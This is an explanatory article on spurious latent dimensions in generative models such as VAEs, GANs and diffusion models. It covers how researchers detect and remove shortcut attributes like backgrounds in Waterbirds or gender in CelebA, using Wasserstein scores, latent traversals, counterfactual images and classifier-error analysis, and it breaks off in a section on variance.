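# Spurious latent dimensions in generative models: how they are found and why some resist removal

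## What is a spurious latent dimension?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images, text or sound. The model represents each image or sentence as a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. Each number in the list is a latent dimension. The dimensions are called "latent", meaning hidden, because the training data contain the pictures but not the numbers. Training determines what each number represents. In a model of face photographs, one dimension may represent the angle of the head and another the colour of the hair.

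A spurious latent dimension encodes a property that correlates with the property of interest in the training data but does not determine it. For example, photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a model trained on them may learn a dimension for water, or a single dimension that combines water and ducks. Anyone who uses that dimension to recognise ducks will miss a duck on a lawn, and changing it to remove the water from a picture may also remove the duck.

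### Latent dimensions in a variational autoencoder

Latent dimensions are easiest to see in a variational autoencoder, or VAE, because it has an explicit list of them and converts images to numbers and back. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built it from two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension $j$. These describe a bell curve of plausible values for that dimension. The model then draws one value from each curve, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns the whole list $z$ back into an image.

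The list is short. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses 10 or 32 dimensions for images of 128 by 128 pixels, which hold 49,152 colour values each. Like many other papers, it represents each image by the means $\mu_j$ and leaves out the noise.

Training adjusts both networks so as to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

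$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$q_\phi(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$ for the image $x$, where $\phi$ is the encoder's weights. The decoder, with weights $\theta$, assigns the probability $p_\theta(x|z)$ to the image given $z$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the random draws of $z$, so the first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution that $z$ should follow when no image is given. Kingma and Welling chose the simplest one, independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

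For bell curves, the KL term is a sum of one penalty per dimension, $\frac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1)$. If the encoder returns a fairly precise value for some image, such as $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, the penalty is about 2.3 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If it returns $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, the penalty is zero, and the decoder receives pure noise from that dimension. A dimension therefore stays in use only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty. A common variant, the Beta-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a factor $\beta$, usually above 1, which increases the penalty.

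The VAE's objective has no term for a task such as identifying a bird's species. It only measures how well the pixels are reconstructed, and a lake or a forest fills a lot of pixels, so using a dimension to encode the background improves the objective. That dimension becomes spurious only later, when somebody wants to use the representation for something other than reconstruction.

"Variance" has two meanings here. The encoder variance $\sigma_j^2$ measures the uncertainty about a single image, while the variance of the means measures how much $\mu_j$ differs from image to image. A dimension that carries a lot of information usually has a small encoder variance and widely spread means, whereas an unused dimension usually has a large encoder variance and means that are close together.

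Other generative models have comparable vectors, but they are less convenient to access. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a random vector into an image, and that vector's coordinates are the latent dimensions. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the vector for a given photograph takes a separate search. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its internal vectors include the starting noise, the intermediate values inside the denoising network (its activations) and the numbers that encode the text prompt. Many diffusion systems run this process in the compressed space of an autoencoder. A language model has a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every piece of text at every layer. In such large vectors a single coordinate often means little, so researchers usually work with directions, which are weighted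 combinations of coordinates.

### Birds on land and water

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

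When a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the type of bird is the target attribute and the background is the spurious attribute. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of cases, but the researchers pasted it in, so changing it never changes the correct label.

An intervention makes that kind of change inside the model. Suppose a VAE has a dimension for background. Selecting the images with a high value on that dimension yields photographs of water, and most of them also show waterbirds because the two usually appear together in the data. An intervention instead takes one image, sets its background dimension to a new value, leaves the other dimensions unchanged and decodes the result. If the water turns into forest and the gull stays a gull, the output is a counterfactual image, the same picture with one attribute changed. A latent traversal moves the dimension through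 a range of values while holding the rest fixed.

Changing the background in an image of a gull often changes the gull too. This is a sign of entanglement, in which one dimension carries several attributes or one attribute is spread over several dimensions. In a disentangled representation, each attribute has its own dimension or block of dimensions. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (Shao, Stelzner and Kersting, 2022) uses a definition of disentanglement with one condition for each form of entanglement. For background, "consistency" requires that the background dimension respond only to background, and "restrictiveness" requires that no other dimension respond to it. A representation can meet one condition and fail the other. If it fails consistency, changing the background dimension also changes other attributes, and if it fails restrictiveness, traces of the old background remain because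 other dimensions still encode it.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, another dataset that recurs in this field. It has about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, with labels for 40 facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the target and gender the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

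Colored MNIST adds colour to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), every digit is red or green, and the task is to predict whether it is below 5. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The data are divided into environments, which are subsets gathered under different conditions. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test time. Shape agrees in 75% of cases in every environment, so colour predicts the label better than shape during training. An ordinary classifier reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% in the test, far below chance. Other researchers colour the digits differently, so results on "Colored MNIST" are not always comparable. Müller and colleagues, for example, used five colours that almost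 always match the digit group.

A drop like that is easy to see because the test reverses the correlation. When the test data resemble the training data, average accuracy can stay high despite the problem. For example, 1,000 images in the Waterbirds proportions would include 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 25 landbirds on water and 475 landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets 950 of them right, for an average accuracy of 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group is one combination of target and spurious attribute. Here it is 0%, because the classifier gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong.

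Real classifiers fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The classifiers fit the training images almost perfectly, including those in the rare groups, so the failure appeared only on new images.

### Background dimensions, mixed dimensions and collapsed dimensions

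When used loosely, the term "spurious dimension" covers three situations that call for different treatment. A dimension may encode only the spurious attribute, it may mix the spurious attribute with the target, or it may have collapsed, meaning that the model does not use it. The table gives invented encoder means for the same 1,000 images, with a pure bird dimension for comparison.

| Group | Images | Background only | Mixed | Bird only | Collapsed |
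|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

For 950 of the 1,000 images, the background dimension, the mixed dimension and the bird dimension have exactly the same values. Their averages over all waterbirds hardly differ either: 1.35, 1.43 and 1.5. Only the 50 images in which bird and background disagree can separate them, and those are the images that a biased dataset lacks. (Statistical tests for finding such dimensions have to cope with this.)

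The distinction matters when someone intervenes on a dimension. Setting the background dimension to zero removes the background's signal and keeps the bird's, while setting the mixed dimension to zero removes part of both. Müller and colleagues found a mixed dimension in chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, where infected patients appeared closer to the scanner than the others because of how the images happened to be collected. Along one dimension of their VAE, the patient's position changed, and the appearance of the lungs could change with it. The change in position was easy to see, so the dimension was good enough for finding suspicious correlations, but the mixing is a serious obstacle to removing position while preserving the lungs. Such mixtures are common where attributes occur together in the data, because of how these models learn.

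Collapsed dimensions are a separate matter. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes the typical trained VAE as having active dimensions, with a small encoder variance, and passive (collapsed) ones, with means near 0, an encoder variance near 1 and no effect on the decoder's output. A passive dimension adds nothing to the training loss and carries only noise. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, attributes part of the collapse to the data, because a model with more dimensions than the images have independent features will leave some unused. The rest comes from training itself, and changing how the noise is scaled cut the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on a set of black-and-white digits.

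Deleting a collapsed dimension is harmless and achieves nothing, because any signal it carries is too weak to make a difference to the decoded image. The dimension may not be completely empty, however. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) found that, in the encoder means, passive dimensions correlate with other dimensions at around 0.2, while active ones correlate with each other at only 0.03 to 0.04. Correlation ignores scale, so a faint residue in the means can produce a sizeable figure.

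### Spurious for which task?

Whether a latent dimension is spurious depends on the task. The background dimension is useful to an ecologist who sorts bird photographs by habitat, for whom the bird is a distraction. Gender is spurious for a classifier of hair colour, but a model that draws portraits needs it.

Formal definitions tend to hide the fact that calling a correlation spurious depends on expectations about other data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that is false of Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label 95% of the time in training. The definition makes sense only if it refers to other images, on which the prediction would fail. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future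 as it did in the past. This definition is better because it makes the expectation explicit, but the data do not contain that expectation.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them closely, to see what researchers mean by "spurious". They found that researchers apply the word to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, fail to generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or do harm. These criteria can conflict. Most nurses in the world are women, so an image generator that draws a woman for every "nurse" follows a stable correlation, which largely passes the test of generalisation but fails the test of harm. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what the developer or user wants.

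Their example is a photograph labelled "tench" (a freshwater fish), which shows a person proudly holding up the fish. The fish is the only thing in the picture that the image collection has a label for, so everything else counts as background. But for anyone who wanted to describe the scene, the person would be the main subject.

A calculation on the latent vectors alone can show that a dimension is associated with the label, but not that the dimension is spurious. Deciding whether the association should exist requires a judgement about the task, which Müller and colleagues deliberately leave to a human.

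### Repairing a classifier and changing a generator

People try to remove a spurious dimension either to stop a classifier from using an attribute or to change what a generator produces. Researchers often switch between these goals without saying so, even though achieving one does not achieve the other.

A classifier is judged only on its predictions, so a spurious attribute can stay in the representation as long as the predictions don't depend on it. If the background has its own dimension, for example, the classifier can give that dimension a weight of zero. Worst-group accuracy measures how well this works.

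Every picture needs a background, so the aim is to make bird and background independent, letting the generator draw any bird on any background. Shao and colleagues describe training data in which each attribute is as common as it should be but the attributes occur in the wrong combinations. A VAE that fits such data well will reproduce those combinations. They showed this on digits where each of the ten shapes had its own colour, so the training set contained only 10 of the 100 possible pairings. When given a digit in an unfamiliar colour, ordinary VAEs sometimes reconstructed it with the wrong colour or even the wrong shape. After further training on 600 examples that varied one attribute and held the other fixed, their model could draw all 100 pairings, most of which it had never received as training images.

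This requirement is stricter than the classifier's. A classifier can give the background zero weight even if it is built on a VAE whose decoder still draws a lake behind every duck. Teaching a generator to put ducks in forests does not improve a classifier already in use unless someone retrains the classifier on the new pictures. A mixed dimension causes trouble for both. A classifier that gives it zero weight loses some information about the bird, and a generator that changes it alters the bird in the picture.

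## How can a latent dimension be linked to a spurious attribute?

Suppose one latent dimension of a trained model is suspected of encoding the background, the camera angle or a person's gender. Three kinds of evidence are relevant. If the dimension takes different values in different classes, it is associated with the label. If changing it changes the background in the decoded image, it affects the generator's output. If a classifier then makes a different prediction for the changed image, the classifier responds to something that changed. None of these findings implies the others. For example, a dimension can be associated with the label even if no classifier uses it.

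### Comparing the classes, one dimension at a time

Association is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires only encoded images and their labels. Müller and colleagues first train a Beta-VAE on the suspect dataset without giving it the labels. They skip the usual random changes to training images because these might erase a shortcut, their term for a spurious correlation that a model can exploit. They then encode every image, keep the means $\mu_j$ and sort them by class.

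For each dimension, they measure the gap between two classes with the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one class to reproduce the distribution of the other. If there are more than two classes, they take the largest gap between any pair, the maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance:

$$\text{MPWD}_j = \max_{c,\,c'} W\big(p(z_j|y=c),\; p(z_j|y=c')\big)$$

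A second score comes from a small classifier. The researchers freeze the encoder, attach a single linear layer and train it to predict the label. The "predictiveness" of dimension $j$ is the sum of its absolute weights, $\sum_c |\theta_{jc}|$, where $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight that connects dimension $j$ to class $c$.

The two scores react to scale in opposite ways. Stretching a dimension to twice its width doubles its Wasserstein distance, but the classifier then needs only half the weight for the same effect. A dimension that ranks high on both is therefore a better candidate than one that ranks high on only one. (The spread of a dimension's values can also serve as a score in its own right, with its own pitfalls.)

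The last step is to inspect the top dimensions visually. For each one, Müller and colleagues run a latent traversal from the lowest to the highest value found in the dataset. They also collect the real images with the most extreme values, which helps to confirm what the decoded images seem to show. One of their datasets, Lemon Quality, has 2,533 photographs labelled "good quality", "bad quality" or "empty background". Moving dimension 2 from −3.75 to 3.64 changed the zoom. Most of the bad lemons had been photographed close up, and the good ones from further away. A viewer can recognise zoom as a spurious attribute because distance from the camera does not affect a lemon's quality.

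The researchers tested the method on six datasets, including one of real and faked speech that they converted into images of sound frequencies over time.

| Dataset | What the label records | Spurious attribute | Rank by Wasserstein distance | Rank by classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | Genuine or faked speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
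| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 | Infected or not | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Quality of the lemon | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The spurious dimension always ranked in the top three, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to review only three dimensions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a dimension picked at random would land in the top three of 32 about 9% of the time. But the result is a weak test of detection, because all six datasets contained a shortcut and five of those shortcuts were already known. Only the one in the lemon dataset was a new discovery. Without a clean dataset for comparison, these figures can't be used to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm.

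The method does have an advantage over heatmaps, the more common tool, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. On the lemons, heatmaps for "good quality" highlighted the background, which hinted at the problem. On CelebA, they highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, but none made the gender shortcut obvious. Gender isn't confined to one part of a photograph, and a traversal can show the whole face changing from female to male.

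Müller and colleagues also report that the outcome depends on the number of latent dimensions and on $\beta$, which they had to tune for each dataset, and that the spurious attribute can end up in a different dimension each time the model is trained. A more serious limit is that a Beta-VAE can give each attribute its own dimension only if the attributes are independent in the data, which they are not when there is a shortcut. The researchers argue that detection can tolerate some mixing, as it did with the chest X-rays. A spurious attribute spread over many dimensions would be harder to detect, since those dimensions might all rank below the top three.

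### Why a person has to decide

A high score cannot distinguish a shortcut from a valid feature, because both correlate with the label. If we use the previous section's invented encoder means for 1,000 bird images, the Wasserstein distance between waterbirds and landbirds is 2.7 for the background dimension, 2.85 for the mixed dimension and 3.0 for the bird dimension. Deleting the highest-scoring dimension would therefore remove the bird dimension, which is the valid feature.

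Müller and colleagues call a strong association necessary for a shortcut but not sufficient. They argue for a human judge because a model learns only from the statistics of its dataset, where water and webbed feet are both good signs of a waterbird. A person knows from outside the dataset that a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. With the scores, the person only has to look at a few rows of decoded pictures instead of thousands of photographs.

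Some researchers have tried to identify spurious dimensions without relying on a person's judgment. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses each dimension's correlation with the label as a training signal, so it can also treat valid dimensions as spurious. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a pretrained model's knowledge in place of a person's. Its central assumption is that "spurious means surprising". The spurious attribute and the task are independent in the broad data used for pretraining, so a strong correlation between them in the new training data should conflict with what the model has learned and produce a large gradient (the signal used to adjust the model's weights).

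This supports Müller and colleagues' argument more than it refutes it, because the extra knowledge still comes from outside the dataset. It would also miss a correlation that was already common in the pretraining data, such as the one between nurses and women, because that correlation would not be surprising, even though somebody might still want to remove it.

### Searching for a bias that nobody has named

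Associations describe the data, but finding out what a trained classifier responds to requires changing its input. A generative model can produce the changed images. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, use such images to search for biases that nobody has thought to check for. They look for a direction in a generator's latent space along which the classifier's predictions change when they should not.

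They represent an attribute by a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space with, say, young faces on one side and old faces on the other. The attribute changes fastest along the hyperplane's normal vector $\mathbf{w}$, which points straight across the boundary. The search starts from an arbitrary hyperplane. The program draws a random latent vector, moves it onto the hyperplane to get a starting point $\mathbf{z}$, and takes $N$ steps of different sizes $\alpha_i$ along $\mathbf{w}$. The generator $G$ turns each resulting vector into an image, and the classifier gives each image a probability $P$ for the target attribute. With $\mathbf{w}$ scaled to length 1, the total variation loss is

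$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|P(G(\mathbf{z}+\alpha_{i+1}\mathbf{w})) - P(G(\mathbf{z}+\alpha_i\mathbf{w}))\big|$$

The loss is small when the predictions change a lot from one image to the next. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give an average change of 0.35 and a loss of about 1.0, while 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give a loss of about 5.3. The program adjusts only the hyperplane to reduce the loss, not the generator or the classifier.

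On its own, this loss has a useless solution, which is the direction of the target attribute itself. A gender classifier's predictions change most when the face changes from male to female, as they should. Li and Xu therefore add an orthogonalization penalty, which pushes $\mathbf{w}$ towards a right angle with the target attribute's direction. Users can also include the directions of known biases in the penalty, so that the search looks for others.

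For the main test, Li and Xu built 480 settings from two collections of simple images, one of toys and one of geometric shapes. In each setting, they biased the classifier by training it on skewed data, then measured the cosine between the direction they found and the true direction of the biased attribute (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The average was 0.23 for the toys and 0.17 for the shapes. The cosine with the target attribute, which should be low, was 0.10 for the toys and 0.13 for the shapes. They rated methods mainly by the difference between the two cosines. Their method scored 0.12 on the toys and 0.05 on the shapes, and the competing methods scored 0.05 or less.

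For comparison, two random directions in the VAEs' ten-dimensional latent space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26. So the search steered away from the target attribute, but on average it came no closer to the planted bias than a random direction would have. The cosine can understate the match, though, because a direction can have components along collapsed dimensions, which lower the cosine without changing the image.

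The results on faces are better. The latent space had 512 dimensions, so chance would give a cosine of about 0.035. The average cosines were 0.06 for a gender classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for one trained on another face collection. The "true" direction was itself an estimate here. Li and Xu used the direction for whichever of four attributes (age, smile, eyeglasses or pose) changed the classifier's predictions most.

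The most persuasive findings are attributes that a person would hardly have guessed. A classifier's confidence that a picture showed a cat depended on the shade of the fur. For towers, it depended on whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and for bedrooms, on the number of beds. Most of the ten participants who viewed the traversals, without being told which method had produced them, named these attributes. With a competing method, their answers varied widely or they could not tell what was changing. Again, a person has to decide whether the number of beds is a spurious sign of a bedroom.

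### Ranking dimensions by their effect on a classifier

One can rank the dimensions a generator already has instead of searching for a direction. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) did this with the GAN StyleGAN2 in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. They used its "StyleSpace", a set of internal coordinates that tend to control separate visual attributes. For an image $G(\mathbf{s})$ generated from the coordinates $\mathbf{s}$, they calculated the gradient $\partial C_i(G(\mathbf{s}))/\partial s_j$, which is how fast the classifier's score $C_i$ for the correct class changes as $s_j$ changes. They averaged this gradient over many images and ranked the coordinates by the average.

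They tested the ranking on handwritten digits, half clean and half blurred and noisy. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy. The images it misclassified differed clearly from those it classified correctly on the three top-ranked dimensions, but showed no difference on three randomly chosen ones. Of the ten most influential dimensions, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid parts of it and one made it fainter.

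The ranking finds dimensions that change the classifier's answer, whether or not they are shortcuts. Some changes turned an image of a 3 into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the classifier was right to change its answer. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small steps. When Le Coz and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, they had to skip some highly ranked dimensions that had no effect on it.

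Many methods explain a smile classifier by showing that its prediction changes when somebody smiles, which is true but not useful. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such explanations trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. Their method, DiVE, trains a VAE and then searches for a small change to an image's latent vector that flips the classifier's prediction. It favours changes that involve few dimensions and keep the image similar, and it produces several explanations that differ from one another.

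To get past the trivial ones, they estimate each dimension's influence with the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the classifier's output probabilities are to that dimension. For a yes-or-no classifier with probability $p$ of "yes", it comes to

$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\partial p/\partial z_j)^2}{p(1-p)}\right]$$

Squaring the gradient prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. In Le Coz and colleagues' ranking, by contrast, a dimension that raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others can average out to nearly zero. Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the most influential dimensions carry the target attribute, so they look for explanations among the others. A refined version also groups dimensions that jointly affect the prediction, so the dimensions that make up a smile stay together.

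An explanation counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's answer but not that of a second, more reliable face-recognition network. For a classifier of young and old faces, 43.5% of the basic method's explanations were non-trivial. Ranking by Fisher information alone did not help (43.0%), but grouping the dimensions raised the figure to 51.1%. The figure for an earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, was 5.1%.

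The researchers also planted a bias by training a smile classifier on photographs in which only the men smiled. When DiVE altered images so that this classifier would label them "smiling", 89% of the results looked male. When the target label was "not smiling", 84% looked female. For a classifier without the planted bias, the figures were 42% and 57%. DiVE therefore showed the direction of the bias clearly but underestimated its strength. It changed the person's gender in only 22% and 36% of cases, whereas the researchers put the classifier's actual bias at 75% and 67%.

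The assumption behind the ranking can also fail when a classifier is badly biased, because the most influential dimension may be the shortcut itself. If a bird classifier relies mainly on water, treating its most influential dimensions as trivial would hide the shortcut.

### Trying the altered image on other classifiers

Someone still has to name what changed in the image, and other classifiers can help. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) alter an image to change one classifier's prediction, then run the altered image through classifiers for other attributes. If an image altered to look less "smiling" also gets a lower score for "arched eyebrows", the smile classifier may be using eyebrows.

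They encode the image as a latent vector $z_0$ and move it against the gradient of the base classifier $f_b$, decoding with $D$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

The program increases the step size $\lambda$ until the base classifier's prediction has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The relative change is the change in another classifier's prediction divided by the change in the base classifier's. If the base classifier's prediction for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other classifier's prediction for "arched eyebrows" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means that the other classifier's prediction barely changed, and a negative value means that it rose as the base classifier's fell.

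To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the original smile classifier's output. On an example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method clearly detected the planted dependence, but the relative change is a poor guide to the size of the dependence, since a weight of 0.3 produced a value close to 1.

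They then averaged the relative change over 400 images for each of several face classifiers. A score based on association would have been wrong about two pairs of attributes. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the predictions, but the relative change between them was low, so the classifier had not used that correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" had little correlation in the data but a high relative change.

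On Waterbirds, the relative change between "waterbird" and "water background" was 0.35 for a standard classifier and 0.25 for one trained by Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimises the error of the worst group. On images that reversed the usual pairing of bird and background, their accuracies were 0.69 and 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A third classifier, trained by another method, had a higher relative change (0.42) and a lower accuracy (0.65). As expected, accuracy was higher where the relative change was lower, but the comparison covers only three classifiers, and the autoencoder had trouble altering birds convincingly.

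Classifiers used as evidence for such a link can themselves be biased. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give low scores to beaches. Changing a farm into a beach would lower both scores, so it would look as though the cow classifier relied on chickens. Bias can also hide a real dependence on beaches. If a supposed beach classifier actually detects the absence of cows, its score will not change when the beach disappears, and the dependence will be missed.

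### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's errors are another source of evidence, and using them requires no generator. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, examine the latent dimensions inside a classifier, in the layer just before its output. For each class $y$, they compare the typical activation of dimension $i$ on images that the classifier gets wrong with its typical activation on images that it gets right:

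$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(\text{wrong predictions}) - \text{median}(\text{correct predictions})$$

A positive score marks the dimension as "biased". On Waterbirds, for example, the misclassified waterbirds are mostly those on land, so a dimension that responds to forest gets a positive score because it is more active on them than on the correctly classified waterbirds. A dimension that responds to water gets its positive score from the landbirds, because the misclassified ones tend to be on water. This score improves on a plain association score because the errors come from the rare images in which bird and background don't match.

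The method sets all biased dimensions to zero and retrains only the final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA, without any labels for background or gender. Some of this gain came from retraining with equal numbers of each class, which gave 82.7% and 53.9% when Zheng and colleagues did it without zeroing any dimensions. The remaining gain, about 10 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA, is evidence that the score identified dimensions that reduced worst-group accuracy.

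The researchers had to calculate the scores on new images. When they used the training images, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.0% and 58.5%, because a classifier that has memorised its training data makes few informative mistakes. They also had to delete the dimensions completely. In one version of the method, keeping 20% of the signal cut worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 87.3% to 71.5%, probably because the retrained layer can increase its weights to make up for a weaker signal.

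NeuronTune does not identify the spurious attribute. Zheng and colleagues stress that a "biased" dimension need not be purely spurious, because the score can also flag valid features. A waterbird that looks like a landbird will activate the dimensions for landbird features, and the classifier may misclassify it as a result. The score shows that high activation is associated with errors, and the retraining experiment shows that the classifier does better without these dimensions.

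### What if a traversal changes several attributes?

Any test that alters a picture is open to the objection that it may have changed more than one attribute. If a step through latent space changes both the pose and the gender of a face, a gender classifier may be reacting to the gender rather than the pose. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes how adding makeup to generated faces could also alter the hair. Makeup does not change hair, but the two are correlated in the training photographs. The paper warns against drawing causal conclusions about attributes, because the latent space does not model causal relationships.

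Li and Xu's measurements also suggest that the directions they found mix attributes. On the toy images, the classifier's prediction changed by an average of 0.13 per step along these directions, compared with 0.06 along the true direction of the biased attribute and 0.05 along that of the target attribute. They think the change is larger because both attributes change together in their traversals. The search favors such directions because it rewards large changes in the prediction, and changing two influential attributes shifts the prediction more than changing one. The orthogonalization penalty only partly corrects for this. On face images, their direction for lighting also changed beards, and another direction affected baldness in men and hair length in women.

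The tests are still useful, although the objection about naming the attribute is correct. The classifier responded to the altered picture, so something in the picture affects its output. That is enough for detection, because a person can check the original photographs, but it doesn't support a numerical claim about one attribute. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) calculates causal scores for individual attributes from generated images, but states that its method "does not effectively disentangle the effects between attributes". Such scores may assign one attribute's effect to another.

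Researchers can measure how much editing one attribute changes others. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) edits one attribute at a time in 1,000 images and uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text, to record what else changes. When the edit targeted the fringe of hair over the forehead, the fringe changed most. However, CLIP learned from pictures and captions that contain their own correlations, so its scores are not neutral. Rodríguez and colleagues found that even DiVE's best version changed 4.6 attributes per explanation on average, although its VAE was designed to keep attributes apart.

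An experiment's design can sometimes rule out the most damaging confusion, which is mistaking a change in the target attribute for a change in a spurious one. In their tests on animals and rooms, Li and Xu used generators trained on a single category. A generator trained only on cats always produces a cat, so the target attribute stays fixed and a change in the classifier's confidence cannot mean that the cat has become a dog. The fur colour may still change along with some other attribute.

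Planting a shortcut allows a stricter check because the right answer is known. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added a copyright tag to face photographs so that it correlated with smiling, then trained a smile classifier on them. DiME, an earlier method that alters images with a diffusion model, flipped the classifier's prediction in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those altered images also flipped the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the first. Most of the changes had exploited quirks of the first network's weights and revealed little about what it had learned.

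Bender and colleagues' own method smooths out such quirks before it searches. It flipped the prediction in 94% of cases, and all of those images also flipped the second network's prediction. The researchers then used the altered images to correct the classifier, with a simulated user who always knew which attribute had changed. Their method's images eliminated 69.6% of the classifier's errors, compared with 3.0% for DiME's. On tissue samples in which the hospital was the spurious attribute, their method's images eliminated only 22.0% of the errors, and DiME's made the classifier slightly worse.

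## What does variance reveal about a spurious dimension, and when does it mislead?

Variance is easier to calculate than a classifier's response to altered images. It requires only the encoded images and sometimes their labels, while altering images requires a generator and usually a person to name what changed. Researchers use variance to find dimensions that a model has stopped using, match dimensions to known attributes, find the directions in which a representation varies most, and check whether an association holds when conditions change. A dimension can score high on one of these measures and low on another, and large variance alone is not a sign that a dimension is spurious.

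### Two dimensions that swap ranks

Suppose a model of bird photographs has two latent dimensions, A and B, and half of the photographs show waterbirds. The law of total variance splits the variance of a dimension $z$ into two parts, where $y$ is the type of bird:

$$\text{Var}(z) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z|y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(z|y)\big]$$

A dimension's total variance is the variance between the class averages plus the variance among images of the same class. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. On dimension A, waterbirds average 1 and landbirds −1, so the variance between classes is 1. The variance within each class is 3, so the total is 4, and the label explains a quarter of it. On dimension B, the averages are 0.9 and −0.9, and the variance within each class is 0.19. The total is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, and the label explains 81% of it.

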